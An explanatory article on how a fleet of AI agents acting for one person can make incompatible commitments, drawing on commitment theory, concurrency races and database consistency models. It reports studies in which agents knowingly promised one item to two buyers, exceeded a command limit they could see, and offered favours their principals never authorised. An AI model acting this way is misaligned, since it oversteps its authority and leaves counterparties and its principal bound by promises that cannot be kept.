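# Keeping one person's AI agents from making incompatible promises

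## How can one person's agents make promises that cannot all be kept?

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It might answer mail, book appointments, place orders or negotiate terms. All the agents acting for one principal at the same time make up a fleet, and any outside person, firm or agent they deal with is a counterparty. The agents in a fleet deal with different counterparties but draw on the same hours, money and freedom to sign contracts, so each can make a sensible promise and the principal can still owe more than it can deliver. Companies face the same problem when two salespeople sell from one warehouse. Computer scientists have studied versions of it in databases and in multi-agent systems, the field concerned with how independent programs interact.

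Fleets of agents are now ordinary products. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on keeping parallel agents from interfering with one another, lists Claude Code, which runs teams of sub-agents side by side; the background agents of OpenAI Codex and Cursor; and Kimi Agent Swarm, which puts up to a hundred agents on one job. When two coding agents clash, they may spoil a file, but usually no outsider has grounds for complaint. Dealing with outsiders is riskier, and *AI Agents are not ready* points out that agents send emails and sign up for services in ways that create commitments and lead third parties to rely on them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 binding deals without checking back with anyone for approval.

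Each of those employees had a single agent in the market, and researchers also tend to picture one agent per person. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) assumes at most one authorised agent per user "for simplicity", though it notes in a footnote that a user could authorise several. Srinivasan (2026) finds that recent legal scholarship also pictures one principal directing one agent.

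Ana, a freelance illustrator, has three AI agents. Her calendar agent arranges meetings and bookings, her purchasing agent buys equipment, and her work agent finds clients and negotiates with them. The work agent may also spend a little to win a job, drawing on the same $1,000 as the purchasing agent. All three may make binding commitments for Ana without asking her first.

### The parts and the life of a promise

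In multi-agent systems a promise of this sort is a commitment, and it has four slots:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)

The debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition comes true. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, use this form, with "antecedent" and "consequent" for the last two slots. Suppose that on Monday Ana's calendar agent writes to a publisher: send the manuscript by noon on Wednesday, and Ana will talk it through with you on Thursday at 3 pm. That message creates

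C(Ana, publisher, the manuscript arrives by Wednesday noon, Ana is on the call on Thursday at 3 pm).

Some definitions of a promise have additional parts. For example, *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) includes the group whose rules govern the promise and which can settle disputes about it.

At first the commitment is conditional, which people usually call an offer. It is already active, since the publisher can oblige Ana to take the call by sending the manuscript, but she has nothing to do yet. If the manuscript has not arrived by noon on Wednesday, the offer expires. If it has, the commitment becomes "detached", in the vocabulary of Telang and colleagues, and Ana must take the call. She fulfils the commitment by joining the call and violates it if she misses it.

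A commitment can also end early, through release or cancellation. The creditor can release the debtor, which Singh counts as neither success nor failure. The debtor can also cancel. Under the rules of Telang and colleagues, cancelling a conditional commitment terminates it, while cancelling a detached one violates it. Ana's calendar agent could therefore withdraw the offer on Tuesday, before the manuscript arrives, and owe nothing, but withdrawing it on Wednesday afternoon would be a breach. This makes a clash much easier to resolve if it is found early.

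Ana's other agents cannot release her from a promise. If the purchasing agent tells the calendar agent to forget the publisher, the publisher still expects a call. Language models do not reliably follow this rule. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated office chat where the assistant had promised a colleague to do something once a condition held, and varied who later called it off. When a peer of that colleague did so and the operator had stated no policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Some of this is forgetting, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake, acting on the promise in 69% of runs after the colleague had cancelled it.

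### Why Ana owes what her agents say

In AI research, "commitment" also has an older meaning, an agent's attachment to its own plan. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* calls this a psychological commitment and distinguishes it from a social commitment, which a debtor owes to a creditor regardless of what either thinks. For example, Ana's work agent may intend to keep Fridays free for drawing without owing that to anyone.

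Singh describes the reverse case, an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every ticket holder but cannot have the goal of seating them all. It counts on no-shows and pays compensation when too many passengers turn up. A friend who promises a lift to the airport and then forgets has also broken a promise, even if he made it in good faith. So it makes no difference to the publisher that the work agent had never heard of Thursday's call. Checking whether each agent's plans are sincere and sensible will therefore not find the problem, because sensible plans can rest on promises that clash.

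According to Singh, Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist who helped establish the social view, holds that a commitment begins only when the creditor accepts it. Otherwise someone could "commit" to harming another person, which would be a threat. Singh thinks the debtor's word is enough. A merchant's offer stands from the moment it is sent, even if the customer takes a while to accept. The merchant is exposed during that time, and a theory that requires acceptance has no good name for this stage. Singh's view is safer to build on for a fleet of agents, because once the calendar agent has offered Thursday at 3 pm, the hour is at risk whether or not anyone has replied.

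Whether a statement counts as an offer depends on convention. Singh notes that a stockbroker's price quote only reports the last trade, while a shop's quote can be an offer to sell, which might stay open for 30 days between businesses or for a minute on an airline's website. An agent can therefore commit Ana to something with a sentence it meant only as information.

The sentence binds Ana, whichever agent wrote it. Singh says a party becomes a debtor through its own communications, which include an earlier message that lets another agent speak for it. Ana's instructions to her agents are that earlier message, so her case is consistent with a standard rule in the theory, repeated in *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), that one agent cannot directly commit another. This rule is why a chatbot's promise that "a colleague will call you back" is empty when the chatbot has no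 way to tell any colleague. Singh also allows agents to contain other agents, as a university signs contracts as one party though many people work inside it. To the publisher, Ana and her three programs are one party in the same way.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national statutes from the UN's trade-law commission, takes a similar position. It was the subject of a General Assembly resolution in December 2024. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not in itself a reason to refuse that attribution. How much Ana must then pay, and to whom, is a separate question of liability.

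### Four ways for promises to collide

Commitments conflict when Ana could keep each of them alone but cannot keep them all. More precisely, a set {c₁, …, cₙ} is a conflict if some possible course of events fulfils each cᵢ, but no possible course of events fulfils all n. The definition uses sets because commitments can conflict even when every pair is compatible. For example, three $400 purchases exceed a $1,000 budget, though any two fit within it.

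A promise that an agent could never have kept is a different problem from promises that conflict. Tang and colleagues call it an empty commitment, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. In their tests, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or claim of this kind in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no description of their own set-up; a frontier model did so in 4.4%. Checking the agent's tools is enough to detect an empty commitment, but not a conflict between promises that could each be kept on their own.

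Conditions can also keep two promises from both falling due. Telang and colleagues imagine two agents who each promise to pay the owner of the last slice of cake a dollar on getting the cake. Only one of them can get it, so at most one dollar ever falls due. Ana's offers do not always have that protection, because if her agents offer the same hour to two people, both can accept.

The simplest kind of conflict is **one exclusive thing promised twice**. Ana's calendar agent has offered a publisher Thursday at 3 pm. Her work agent then tells a games studio that is hiring that she can do an interview at the same time. She cannot meet both, so one of them has to move or go without.

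**An overdrawn shared quantity** can be fixed in more ways. The purchasing agent sees that the $1,000 will cover a $600 monitor and orders one. The work agent sees the same $1,000 and pays $600 for a stand at a trade fair. Together they have spent $1,200. Neither purchase is the wrong one, and either a cheaper monitor or a smaller stand would solve the problem. The same thing can happen with Ana's weekly working hours or a shop's stock.

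**Contradictory terms** can arise even when Ana has enough time and money. Her work agent signs a contract with a sportswear brand that bars her from working for its competitors until June. In April, her calendar agent accepts a paid half-day workshop at a rival brand because she is free that afternoon and the fee is good. Ana now has to break the first agreement by giving the workshop or the second by skipping it. Adding up hours or dollars won't reveal this conflict, because finding it requires reading the clause and knowing that the two companies compete.

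Agents can also make **two purchases for one need**. Suppose Ana's drawing tablet dies. Her purchasing agent orders a replacement for $300, while her work agent, which has just won a job that requires a tablet, orders one from another shop for $280. Ana has enough money for both, and both shops get paid. The two orders are compatible with each other, but Ana wanted only one tablet. They become a conflict once her wish is a rule for the whole fleet, an invariant such as "buy at most one tablet", because the agents cannot then honour both orders and the rule. Anthropic reports a similar case in *Project Deal*, where an agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. Only one agent was involved, working from an interview of less than ten minutes, but like Ana's second buyer it had no information that the need had already been met.

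The budget is somewhat two-sided in the same way. If Ana has savings, paying the $1,200 breaks only her own rule, and she bears the loss. If the $1,000 is all she has, a seller goes unpaid.

Builders of planning systems encounter several of these cases. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes a system in which separate agents plan separate days of one trip, and warns that independent planners may overspend or double-book. The system therefore checks every action against three rules: stay within the total budget, never use a venue twice, and keep to one consistent mode of transport between cities. The paper limits its claim to conflicts over resources, and Ana's exclusivity clause would pass all three checks.

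### What a single principal changes

Conflicts are harder to resolve when the agents have different owners. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which presents a protocol for such agents, describes two engineers on one team. Alice's agent sets out to patch a bug in the login code while Bob's agent starts to reorganise the same files, and neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. According to the paper, such a group lacks a decision-maker who can end a dispute by fiat, grounds for trusting one another's agents (which may have reasons to misreport), and an audit log inside one organisation.

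Ana has the first of these and can arrange the others. She can set a rule that existing clients come before prospective ones, which settles the Thursday conflict in the publisher's favour. Her purchasing agent and calendar agent both work for her, so there is no rival owner for whom one might deceive the other. She can also order all three agents to record every promise in a shared commitment registry and to read it before making another. Strangers would have to negotiate each of these points.

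However, Ana has no authority over the counterparties. She can order the work agent to give up Thursday at 3 pm, but the studio doesn't have to release her from her promise. In the worst case, Alice and Bob can restore yesterday's files, whereas Ana needs the studio's consent or has to make amends.

The power to settle a clash does not help anyone notice it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested teams of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) on a task with a shared limit of 20 command runs. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five trials, although no single run was a mistake. Five trials of one task is a small sample, but a larger audit cited in *CoAgent* found similar failures. It covered more than 200 multi-agent traces and attributed over a third of all failures to misalignment between agents, including agents that acted on the same resource unaware of each other.

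Some of that ignorance is deliberate, even within one fleet. Ana's purchasing agent has a top price that no seller should learn. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark of agents' loyalty, hides the principal's private facts, limits and instructions from the counterparty in its negotiations, and counts both indirect signals and outright disclosure as leaks. Because an agent cannot leak what it does not know, a cautious principal will tell the agents that talk to outsiders, which are also the ones that make the promises, as little as possible.

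*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) examines a commercial version of this problem. An airline has to house the passengers of a disrupted flight, and because no single hotel has enough rooms, it bargains with three competing hotels out of one budget. Each hotel may see only its own exchange, and only the airline can compare the three deals. The design splits the airline's side into a private planner, which has all the information, and an emissary, which talks to the hotels. A fixed filter between the two works as long as the emissary only passes on approved values. It fails once the emissary haggles, because the price it offers one hotel depends on what the others have asked, and so reveals something about those negotiations. This is a design study with a sandbox, and it identifies where information leaks but does not measure how much would leak in real bargaining.

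Ana's agents may also come from three different companies. Fortune (2026) describes a shopper who asks an agent only to find a shirt, but the agent buys it. The purchase runs through several firms' systems, and each firm can verify only the part it sees. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for their users. But if Ana's three agents keep separate logs, the calendar agent would still have no record of what the work agent promised an hour ago.

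Delays also affect agents that share an owner. Agents may run for hours or even days, as *CoAgent* notes, so a balance or free slot that one of them read at the start may be gone by the time it commits. Counterparties add delays too. In Eberhardt and Habiba's hotel case, a late confirmation can leave the airline unsure whether it is already bound. If the publisher sends the manuscript at 11:55 on Wednesday and the message sits unread until 2:00, Ana already owes the call, but none of her agents can take that into account during those two hours.

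## Why is it not enough for each agent to be careful?

Telling every agent to check before it promises is not enough to prevent incompatible promises. Ana could instruct her calendar agent and her work agent never to offer an hour without first reading her calendar. Both could follow that rule and still promise Thursday at 3 pm to different people.

### Two agents find the same free hour

Suppose the publisher and the games studio both ask for that hour on the same morning.

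| Time | Calendar agent | Work agent | Thursday 3 pm in Ana's calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | reads the calendar | | free |
| 10:00:05 | drafts an offer to the publisher | reads the calendar | free |
| 10:00:20 | sends the offer | drafts a reply to the studio | free |
| 10:00:25 | enters the call | still drafting | publisher |
| 10:00:40 | | sends the reply | publisher |
| 10:00:45 | | enters the interview | publisher and studio |

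Each agent checked the calendar and found the hour free. If one had finished before the other began, the second would have seen the first's entry and proposed another time. Programmers call this kind of timing-dependent error a race.

*S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating language-model agents that share data, defines the pattern only by the order of events. Two agents read the same version of a record, each prepares a change, and both save their changes without rereading the record after the first save. A program can detect this in a log without understanding the entries. The pattern doesn't always cause harm. Two agents that read the same calendar and book different hours also fit the definition, but Ana can keep both appointments. In a worse case, the second save overwrites the first, and the calendar shows only one of the two appointments Ana is committed to.

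A language model can take several seconds to draft even a single message, and the information it is working from can change in that time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives a constructed example from travel booking. A flight agent reads that the trip is on 14 June and starts to draft a reservation. Meanwhile, the traveller uses another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The flight agent then books a flight for the 14th, although no part of the software has malfunctioned.

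Reading the calendar again just before sending would shorten the gap but not close it, since the other agent can still act in between. Closing it requires making the check and the reservation a single step that no other agent can interrupt. A model cannot ensure this by thinking harder, so it is a job for the runtime, the trusted software that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. How fresh the shared data must be for a given promise is a question about consistency models, the guarantees databases give about what each reader may see. Ana could also avoid the race by running one agent at a time, but as *CoAgent* points out, that gives up the benefit of having several.

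### When the deciding fact is out of view

At 10:00:40 the work agent's context, meaning the text it has to go on, still includes a calendar with Thursday at 3 pm free. The context would be the same if the calendar agent had never written to the publisher. Heng's *Global Coherence* states exactly when this kind of ignorance leads to failure, in a result called the Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem. "Aliasing" means that different situations look alike.

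Call each way things might stand a world. In world x, let Ω(x) be what the agent observes and C(x) the set of actions that are valid there. A policy π picks one action for each observation. A policy that picks a valid action in every world exists if and only if, for every observation y,

⋂ { C(x) : Ω(x) = y } ≠ ∅.

In words, all the worlds that could lie behind an observation must have at least one valid action in common.

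A policy's action depends only on the observation, so it is the same in every world that produces y. If the policy is always valid, that action must be valid in all of those worlds, so it lies in the intersection. Conversely, if every intersection contains at least one action, choosing one from each gives an always-valid policy.

Now suppose Ana has told her work agent to accept the time a client asks for if she is free, and otherwise to propose Friday. The agent observes a free slot and a request from the studio. There are two worlds behind that observation:

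- In world F the hour really is free, so C(F) = {accept Thursday}.
- In world T the publisher already has the hour, so C(T) = {propose Friday}.

The two sets have nothing in common, so no policy is right in both worlds, however well the model reasons.

The result depends heavily on which replies count as valid. If Ana also allows the reply "I'll confirm this afternoon", that reply is valid in both worlds and the impossibility disappears. Heng notes this and lists declining, escalating and asking for confirmation among the ways out. These options slow progress, and an agent that always defers never books anything, so they suit cases where waiting does little harm. A careful agent can therefore avoid incompatible promises even with a partial view, provided the studio is willing to wait and someone can find out the answer.

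Her agents could also talk to each other. Heng proves as a corollary that if agents only exchange messages and observe nothing new, their whole conversation depends on what they jointly knew at the start. That is enough in the Thursday case, because the calendar agent knows about its offer to the publisher and the work agent could ask it. Heng would class a failure to ask as a fault in the protocol, not an impossibility. But if Ana has just agreed by phone to see her dentist at that hour, none of the agents knows, and they can't find out by talking to each other. Even when one of them does know, the agent that makes the promise is limited by what it has itself seen or heard.

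Guessing also has a limit. Suppose the studio wants an immediate answer and offers Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, but two of those days are taken and the work agent cannot see which. There are three possible cases, each with a different right answer, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Because it behaves the same way in all three, its chances of naming each day add up to at most 1, so in at least one case it succeeds no more than a third of the time. With k such cases, the bound is 1/k. Random choice works better when some answers are right in more than one case. If only one of the three days is taken, any fixed choice fails in one case, while a random choice succeeds two-thirds of the time in every case.

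A tool helps an agent avoid a conflict only if the tool's answer depends on whether another agent has already made an incompatible promise. The agent can find that out from a record of what the other agents have promised, but not by rereading the same out-of-date calendar.

### What models do when the fact is missing

Heng tested this on 40 pairs of tasks with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. Each task was a log of 60 events in which three teams changed, reverted and reapplied versions of one shared setting, and the model had to name the version currently in force. Heng showed the last event in one task of each pair and hid it in the other. Hiding it left three possible histories with three different answers, so a random guess among them had a one in three chance of being right.

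| Set-up | Correct, event visible | Correct, event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17, 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that can read the event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

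The best result without the missing fact, 17 of 40, is not significantly above chance (p = 0.14). This is expected, since the theorem implies that no method could reliably beat one in three without that fact. The study also shows that the tasks were otherwise easy. Agents succeeded when given the fact in a single sentence, but extra reasoning, a second role and voting could not make up for its absence.

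It also shows how models answer when they aren't told what has changed. In a companion study, Heng gave 80 new tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both got all 80 right when told the current version. Without it, Opus got between 13 and 21 right, depending on the set-up, and Haiku got between 0 and 6. Random guessing would get about 27 right. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version that was in force before the hidden event. It answered as if nothing had changed, as an agent does when it relies on a calendar it read ten minutes ago.

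These artificial tasks were designed so that the missing event always mattered, and they don't show how often real agents lack a deciding fact. The model also had to name a version, whereas Ana's agents can decline or ask. Given that option, gpt-6-sol might have used it, because its stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden.

### A budget that every agent can see

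Agents can overspend a shared budget even when each has complete information about its current state. Heng's proposition on shared budgets applies to any budget B ≥ 1 and any team of two or more agents. Two of the agents can each make a payment that is valid from the same starting state, but the two payments together exceed B. For example, if nothing has been spent and two agents each pay out all of B, each payment is within the limit but the total is 2B.

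That is how Ana's agents could spend $1,200 even though both could see that the balance was $1,000. Each checked its own payment correctly, but neither could check the sum. Heng concludes that any limit that spans several agents needs an owner. That can be a ledger that checks the total at each payment. Alternatively, the principal can divide the money beforehand and give each agent sole control of one portion, an arrangement called escrow.

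Heng tested this idea in trials with a shared limit of 20 command runs. The task comes from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses operating-system permissions to keep the three roles separate. The planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit anything. The executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. The verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then passes or fails the work. Heng had gpt-6-sol play all three roles and ran five trials of each version.

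The ordinary teams all broke the limit, using between 57 and 72 runs. When Heng showed the agents the live count, they still went over in four of five trials, though the median fell from 70 runs to 29. When the runtime refused every run after the twentieth, no team went over, though agents made between 1 and 32 further attempts per trial. Enforcement did not visibly hurt the work. The average score for partial progress on this task was 0.874 with enforcement and 0.860 for ordinary teams. Even so, across this and two other tasks, teams with the enforcing runtime fully passed only 2 of 15 trials, and ordinary teams passed none.

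In an earlier round of the study, Heng's first guard made no difference because it counted entries in the task's internal ledger instead of the shell commands. The teams were issuing 22 to 67 of those commands against the limit of 20. Ana could make the same mistake with a guard that monitors her credit card while the work agent pays for a trade-fair stand by bank transfer.

At 95% confidence, five violations in five trials are consistent with any true rate above about 48%, and four in five with any rate from about 28% to 99%. We therefore cannot tell from these trials whether showing the count makes violations rarer. A later round of five trials with a live counter, using the same random seeds, again produced four violations, which makes a fluke less likely. The zero for the enforcing runtime is more certain, because a program that refuses the twenty-first run will refuse it every time.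 All of these results come from one task and one model.

The results also do not cleanly demonstrate the race. Three agents that each read "19 used" and then acted at once would exceed the limit by two, but the median was 29 runs, which is nine over. Some agents had probably seen that the limit had been reached and continued anyway. The study is good evidence that showing agents a limit does not make them keep to it, but part of the reason may be disobedience, which a better model could fix.

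### Promises to outsiders

In these experiments, no outsider relied on what the agents did. No published experiment appears to have given one user several agents and counted how often they made incompatible promises to different outsiders.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It simulates a second-hand market of 100 agents, each acting for a different user. The platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so a seller can promise the same item to several buyers. In each of three such markets, each of five models took over the same 20 agents for seven simulated days. All five tried to promise one item to more than one buyer, although they had ordinary instructions to trade honestly. They made 71 such attempts in total, and 107 when the prompt added sales targets and deadlines.

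These sellers could see their accepted offers and scheduled meetings on the platform, though no field marked the item itself as taken. One GPT-5.5 agent with a single tablet promised it to one buyer and then offered it to a second as a backup. It noted "a potential double sale situation which is problematic" in its reasoning, but confirmed its side of both sales anyway. Only 207 of the 18,929 market views shown to the tested agents listed two or more accepted deals for one listing, and in 34 of those the seller went on to accept or counter another offer.

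These numbers are hard to apply to Ana. Her agents may not see one another's promises, which should make conflicts more common, but each agent also handles fewer deals than a busy market seller, which should make them rarer. The rate for a fleet is therefore unknown.

Other experiments do not show promises conflicting, for different reasons. Tang and colleagues' tests of empty commitments end after a single reply, before a second promise could conflict with the first. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) studies a buyer who negotiates with several sellers at once and can keep only one deal, but it treats the problem as choosing how many negotiations to open and what price cap to set. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents represented two employees in a negotiation over a work ticket. In 31 of 180 cases an agent offered the other side a favour, such as a code review or "I owe you one", and no employee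 had authorised any of these. Claude Opus 5 did so in 11 of 20 cases and gpt-5.6-sol never did. A fleet would have trouble tracking such promises, since an agent that offers a favour out of politeness may not record it.

### Would a better model or a manager help?

A better model would help with part of this. The tablet seller and the teams that exceeded a limit they could see had the information they needed, and a more disciplined agent would have stopped. A better agent might also notice that its calendar data is old, ask the other agents before it promises, or tell the studio it will confirm later. But newer models do not always do better. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 made 16 attempts to promise an item twice, compared with 7 for GPT-5.4, on a similar number of sales (214 and 202).

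Better reasoning can't give an agent a fact that is missing from its context, or let it see a promise that another agent will make two seconds from now. If Ana's agents can each commit her, act at the same time, and have no shared step that can block one of them, they can make incompatible promises however skilled they are. Better models should make this rarer, mostly by asking and waiting more often.

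The other natural proposal is to add a manager agent that supervises the rest. Heng replies that a manager is one more model with its own partial view, and that the teams in the budget study overspent despite having a planner and a verifier. The first objection holds for a manager that only receives reports. If the work agent reports its promise to the studio after making it, the manager can detect the clash only when Ana already owes both hours.

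The second half is weaker, because neither the planner nor the verifier could refuse a command. A manager that had to approve every promise, one at a time, would have the information about the publisher before it answered the studio. The Thursday race could not occur unless Ana made promises without going through the manager. Heng accepts that a central agent works when it holds the shared information. The protection then comes from the rule that no promise goes out without the manager's approval, and ordinary software can enforce that rule for promises of hours and dollars without a language model. Nobody seems to have tested a manager with such a veto on promises to outsiders.

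A manager that is a language model can also make mistakes. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49% of the submissions that an automatic grader rejected. Counting the many missing verdicts as refusals lowers that to 22%. Information also got lost between the planner and the executor. Only about a fifth of the key terms from the requirements that the planner passed on appeared in what the executor did, although the measure misses paraphrases. Judging code is harder than comparing two times in a calendar, so a manager should do better on Thursday's clash than these figures suggest. It would have less of an advantage with the exclusivity clause in Ana's sportswear contract, because applying that clause takes judgement.

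Ana could be the manager herself and approve every promise. Kim and colleagues also ran 17 sessions in which one person worked with two agents. The median session took three minutes, and 16 of the 17 ended with the work certified as a pass. Someone who approves requests at that pace is unlikely to remember on her own that Thursday at 3 pm is already promised to the publisher. She would need to see the earlier promise next to the new one.

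## Which promises require agents to coordinate first?

Agents need to coordinate before making a promise that uses up something another agent could promise at the same time, such as Ana's last free hour on Thursday. A note that she prefers morning meetings uses nothing up, so any agent can add it without coordinating. Database researchers have a test for telling these cases apart. They have also defined a range of weaker and stronger consistency models, and Ana can choose one to suit the promise.

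Suppose her agents record their promises in a database that keeps copies of its data in several places. An agent groups its reads and writes into a transaction. The database either commits the transaction, so all its writes take effect, or aborts it, so none do.

### What each agent may see

**Eventual consistency** guarantees only that copies of shared data will match once the agents stop writing and the copies can reach one another. Until then, an agent may see an old version, so two agents can both promise Thursday at 3 pm. Merging the copies can then hide the mistake, because many systems keep only the latest write. *S-Bus* reports 20 trials in which four agents wrote to one shared entry under that rule, and writes disappeared without warning in all 20.

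**Causal consistency** also guarantees that an agent that sees an entry can see the earlier entries that led to it. Suppose the calendar agent moves the publisher's call to Friday at 10 am, then leaves the work agent a note to offer the studio any free hour. Under eventual consistency, the note can arrive before the move, so the work agent may offer the studio Friday at 10. Under causal consistency, an agent that can read the note can also see the move. Causal consistency doesn't prevent conflicts between two agents that act independently, because neither agent's entry led to the other's.

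**Snapshot isolation** gives each transaction a fixed picture of the database from the moment the transaction began. The transaction can commit only if no other transaction has since committed a change to a record that it also changed. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) calls this rule "first-committer-wins". If Ana's calendar has one record for Thursday at 3 pm, the second agent to book it fails. But if every appointment is a new record, two agents can both book that time because they change different records.

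**Serializability** requires the outcome to match some order in which the transactions ran one at a time. If each agent keeps Ana's rules when it works alone, the agents also keep them when they work at the same time. However, that order can differ from the order in which the transactions actually happened. The work agent might read the calendar at 10:05, see it as it stood at 9:55, and miss a booking the calendar agent made at 10:00. If the work agent then tries to book the same hour, the database will abort one of the transactions. If it only reads the calendar and then emails the studio that Ana is free, the database won't abort either transaction, because the read is valid in an order that places it before the booking.

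**Linearizability** closes that gap. Each operation takes effect at a single instant between its start and its finish, so every read that starts after a booking finishes will show it. But the guarantee applies only to individual operations. Reading the calendar and then writing to it are two operations, so the race described earlier can still happen. Ana needs a single "book if free" operation, or a database that is serializable as well as linearizable.

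### How two valid entries break a rule

Snapshot isolation allows an error called write skew, in which two transactions read the same or related data, write to different records, and together break a rule that neither would break alone.

Ana's exclusivity clause can fail this way. Suppose the sportswear contract and the rival's workshop come up on the same morning. The work agent reads Ana's bookings, finds none with a competitor, and records the contract. The calendar agent reads her contracts, finds no exclusivity clause, and records the workshop. Let x be the bookings and y the contracts, and let r, w and c stand for read, write and commit. With the work agent as transaction 1 and the calendar agent as transaction 2, the events follow a pattern set out in *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024):

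r₁[x] r₂[y] w₁[y] w₂[x] c₁ c₂

Snapshot isolation accepts both transactions because one wrote to y and the other to x. If the work agent had finished first, the calendar agent would have read the clause and declined the workshop; in the opposite order, the work agent would have seen the workshop and not signed. Neither order produces both entries, so a serializable database must abort one transaction. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) explains how a database can recognise the problem. Each transaction missed the other's write, so each would have to come before the other, which is impossible.

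A limit on working hours can be broken in the same way. Berenson and colleagues describe a rule that a set of tasks may not add up to more than eight hours. Two transactions each read a total of seven hours, and each adds a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Locking the existing tasks would not have helped, because each transaction added a record that did not exist when the other checked the total.

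Write skew is especially hard to notice when each agent in a fleet sees only part of the data. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines write skew among sub-agents as the violation of a rule that spans several of their views and that none of them could have broken alone.

Ana can prevent it without full serializability by keeping one record of Friday's total hours and making every agent update it when adding a job. If two agents tried to add jobs at the same time, snapshot isolation would stop the second because both would be updating the same record. Ports and Grittner describe this method, and Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora DSQL*, recommend a version of it to customers of Amazon's database of that name. The database currently offers only snapshot isolation combined with linearizability, so its users have to guard against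 write skew themselves. Brooker and colleagues add that few customers of Amazon's older Aurora databases choose the serializable setting for live applications. An agent developer who accepts a database's default may therefore get less protection than expected. Ports and Grittner found that their serializable mode reduced performance by less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation, a difference that would hardly matter for three agents.

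### When the connection drops

Suppose the work agent can still email the studio but cannot reach the shared calendar. The studio asks for Thursday at 3 pm. The agent can refuse to promise that hour until it can reach the calendar again, or promise it now and risk a conflict.

This is the choice in the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a web service cannot guarantee all three, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency here means linearizability, availability means that every request gets an answer, and partition tolerance means that the service keeps its guarantees when the network splits into parts that cannot exchange messages. Nobody can rule out a network failure, so designers choose between consistency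 and availability, as *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) points out, although people often summarise the theorem as "pick two of three".

An example with two copies of the calendar shows why. Suppose the connection between them fails, and the calendar agent then books Thursday for the publisher on one copy. When the work agent reads the other copy, linearizability requires the answer "taken". But no message about the booking has reached that copy, so it looks the same as it would if the hour were still free. As in Heng's theorem about hidden facts, no single answer is right in both cases, yet availability requires the copy to give one.

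Weaker consistency models, such as causal consistency, remain possible when a connection is lost. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) shows that no isolation level that prevents lost updates, where one transaction overwrites another's change without having seen it, can stay both available and consistent across a split. This rules out snapshot isolation and serializability. The paper also recovers an earlier result that a form of causal consistency that respects real time is the strongest guarantee available to a system that always answers and keeps passing on updates.

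Aurora DSQL is designed to stay consistent. If one of three regions loses contact with the others, the other two keep working, and clients on the cut-off side have to wait. Ana could decide for each promise whether her agents should wait. She would probably want them to wait before signing an exclusivity clause, but to risk a conflict when booking a restaurant table that she can cancel for free.

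Coordination also takes time when the network is working, but the delay is small compared with the time a model takes to draft an email. Brooker and colleagues report an average round trip of 62 milliseconds between Virginia and Oregon. In their test across Virginia and Ohio, 99% of commits finished within about 30 milliseconds. Redoing a model's work after an abort can add more overhead. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a serializable form of snapshot isolation increased token use by about 8% on one of three workloads and had no clear effect on the others.

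### A test for promises that can go ahead

Using the strongest guarantee for everything would be safe, but agents would then have to stop whenever the connection failed. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives a test called invariant confluence for identifying operations that can safely continue. An operation passes if, when agents each follow the rules while disconnected, merging their records cannot break a rule.

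Let D be a set of records, and let I(D) be true when D obeys all of Ana's rules. In the simplest case, merging two copies means taking every record found in either of them. A set of operations is invariant confluent if

I(D₁ ∪ D₂) is true

for all D₁ and D₂ that the agents can reach from a common starting point, using only those operations and merges, without breaking a rule along the way.

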